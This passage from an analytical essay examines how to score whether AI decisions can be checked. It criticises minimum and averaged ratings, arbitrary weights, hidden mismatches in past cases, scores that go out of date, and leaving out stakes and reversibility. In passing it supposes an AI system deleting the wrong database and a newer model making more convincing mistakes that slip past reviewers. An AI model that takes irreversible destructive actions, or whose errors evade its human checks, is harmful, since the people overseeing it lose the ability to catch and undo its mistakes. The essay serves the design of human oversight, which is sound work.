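Taking the minimum also fails when someone can check an answer by inspecting it. A proof of a new theorem may have no comparable cases, so its minimum would be close to zero, yet a proof checker can settle whether it is correct. Most of the six conditions matter only when we judge a decision by its outcome or by a track record. A rating should start by asking whether anyone can inspect the answer directly. If so, only the accuracy and cost of the inspection matter.

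The minimum also exaggerates raters' mistakes. Suppose a decision deserves 6 on all six conditions, and a rater is equally likely to give 5, 6 or 7 on each. There is a 91% chance that at least one score will be a 5, which makes the minimum too low. The average will typically be off by only a third of a point.

It would make more sense to let a low score on one condition fail the whole rating only when no other condition can make up for it. For a decision we judge by its results, the conditions that nothing else can replace are feedback accurate enough to learn from and cases that match the ones we care about. The remaining scores could be averaged, since strengths and weaknesses among them partly cancel out. A company should keep the separate scores whatever formula it uses, because a manager can't tell from a single number whether results are slow or missing.

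### Arbitrary weights

Critics can fairly call the weights in any such average arbitrary, because the definition of checkability doesn't determine which weighting is right. In the table, the loan for all applicants scores higher than the sepsis alert when the six conditions count equally. The alert would score higher if the match of settings counted for more than 40% of the total and the other five conditions shared the rest.

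In principle, researchers could plant errors in many kinds of task and fit the weights that best predict where reviewers find them. Until then, equal weights are a reasonable choice for conditions that can offset one another, since formulas with equal weights often predict well. But an average can't give each condition a veto, whatever the weights. Even if the match score counted for half the total, the loan would get 4.9, although nobody would know anything about the refused applicants.

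### Mismatches that raters cannot see

A rater who doesn't know about the refused applicants will give the bank 8 for match, just as the physician who spread typhoid would have rated his own feedback highly. Three AI models that read the same description of the job would probably also give it an 8, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

Better instructions would help with mismatches that people already understand. The form could replace the request for a score with three questions: how did each past case get into the records, does anyone follow up the rejected ones, and does the decision itself affect the result? A bank employee can answer these without knowing statistics. If nobody knows the answer, the match should get a low score until somebody finds out.

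A mismatch that nobody has thought of will still go undetected, which is a reason to treat high scores with more suspicion than low ones. Bara's framework has a sensible safeguard for one of its inputs. An AI system starts as "unproven" on every new type of task, whatever it can do on other tasks, and improves its rating only through results.

### Scores that age

Ratings also go out of date, because the technology changes much faster than descriptions of the work. When Gan rebuilt the scores for production and judgment with O*NET's 2026 task descriptions instead of the 2021 ones, the two sets of occupation scores correlated at 0.996. However, an AI system that writes machine-checkable proofs may now be able to verify a software library that once needed years of expert work to verify, which would raise the library's score for cost. A new model might also make more convincing mistakes, so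 that reviewers who used to catch most errors now miss them.

The raters change as well. Researchers quoted in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* note that developers update AI models continuously and train them on different data, and recommend reporting results from several models. If a task's score rises from 50 to 60 between two years, the task may have become easier to check, or the new model may just give higher scores. A company can tell these explanations apart by having the new model rate the old descriptions again.

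The RL Feasibility Index also instructs the model to consider methods that might plausibly exist within five years. That makes sense for an index of future automation, but a hospital deciding whether to use a system next week needs to know what its staff can check now.

### What checkability leaves out

A decision that is easy to check can still be a bad one to delegate if the check comes after the harm. If an AI system deletes the wrong database, people will know within minutes, but they can't restore the data without a backup. A rating should therefore record whether people can inspect the work before it takes effect.

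Even a good check lets some errors through. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 95% of them. One case in 1,000 will then contain an uncaught mistake. That rate is fine for draft emails but unacceptable for doses of a dangerous drug, although both tasks would get the same score for checkability.

Including the stakes in the average would make the rating worse, because a high score for easy checking could then offset the risk of a catastrophic error. It is better to rate the stakes separately, as Bara does. In Bara's scheme, a well-defined, easily verified task at which AI has a long record of success reaches tier 4 if an error would do little harm, but only tier 2, with a person reviewing every result, if the harm would be serious. Tomašev and colleagues also list the severity of a failure and whether it can be undone separately from verifiability. Under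 Singapore's guidance on AI agents, as Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* summarises it, organisations should likewise consider how much error their field can tolerate and whether they can reverse what an agent does.

A poor rating can also be unimportant when the stakes are low. Nobody can establish whether an AI system picked the best film for an evening, but a bad choice wastes only a couple of hours.
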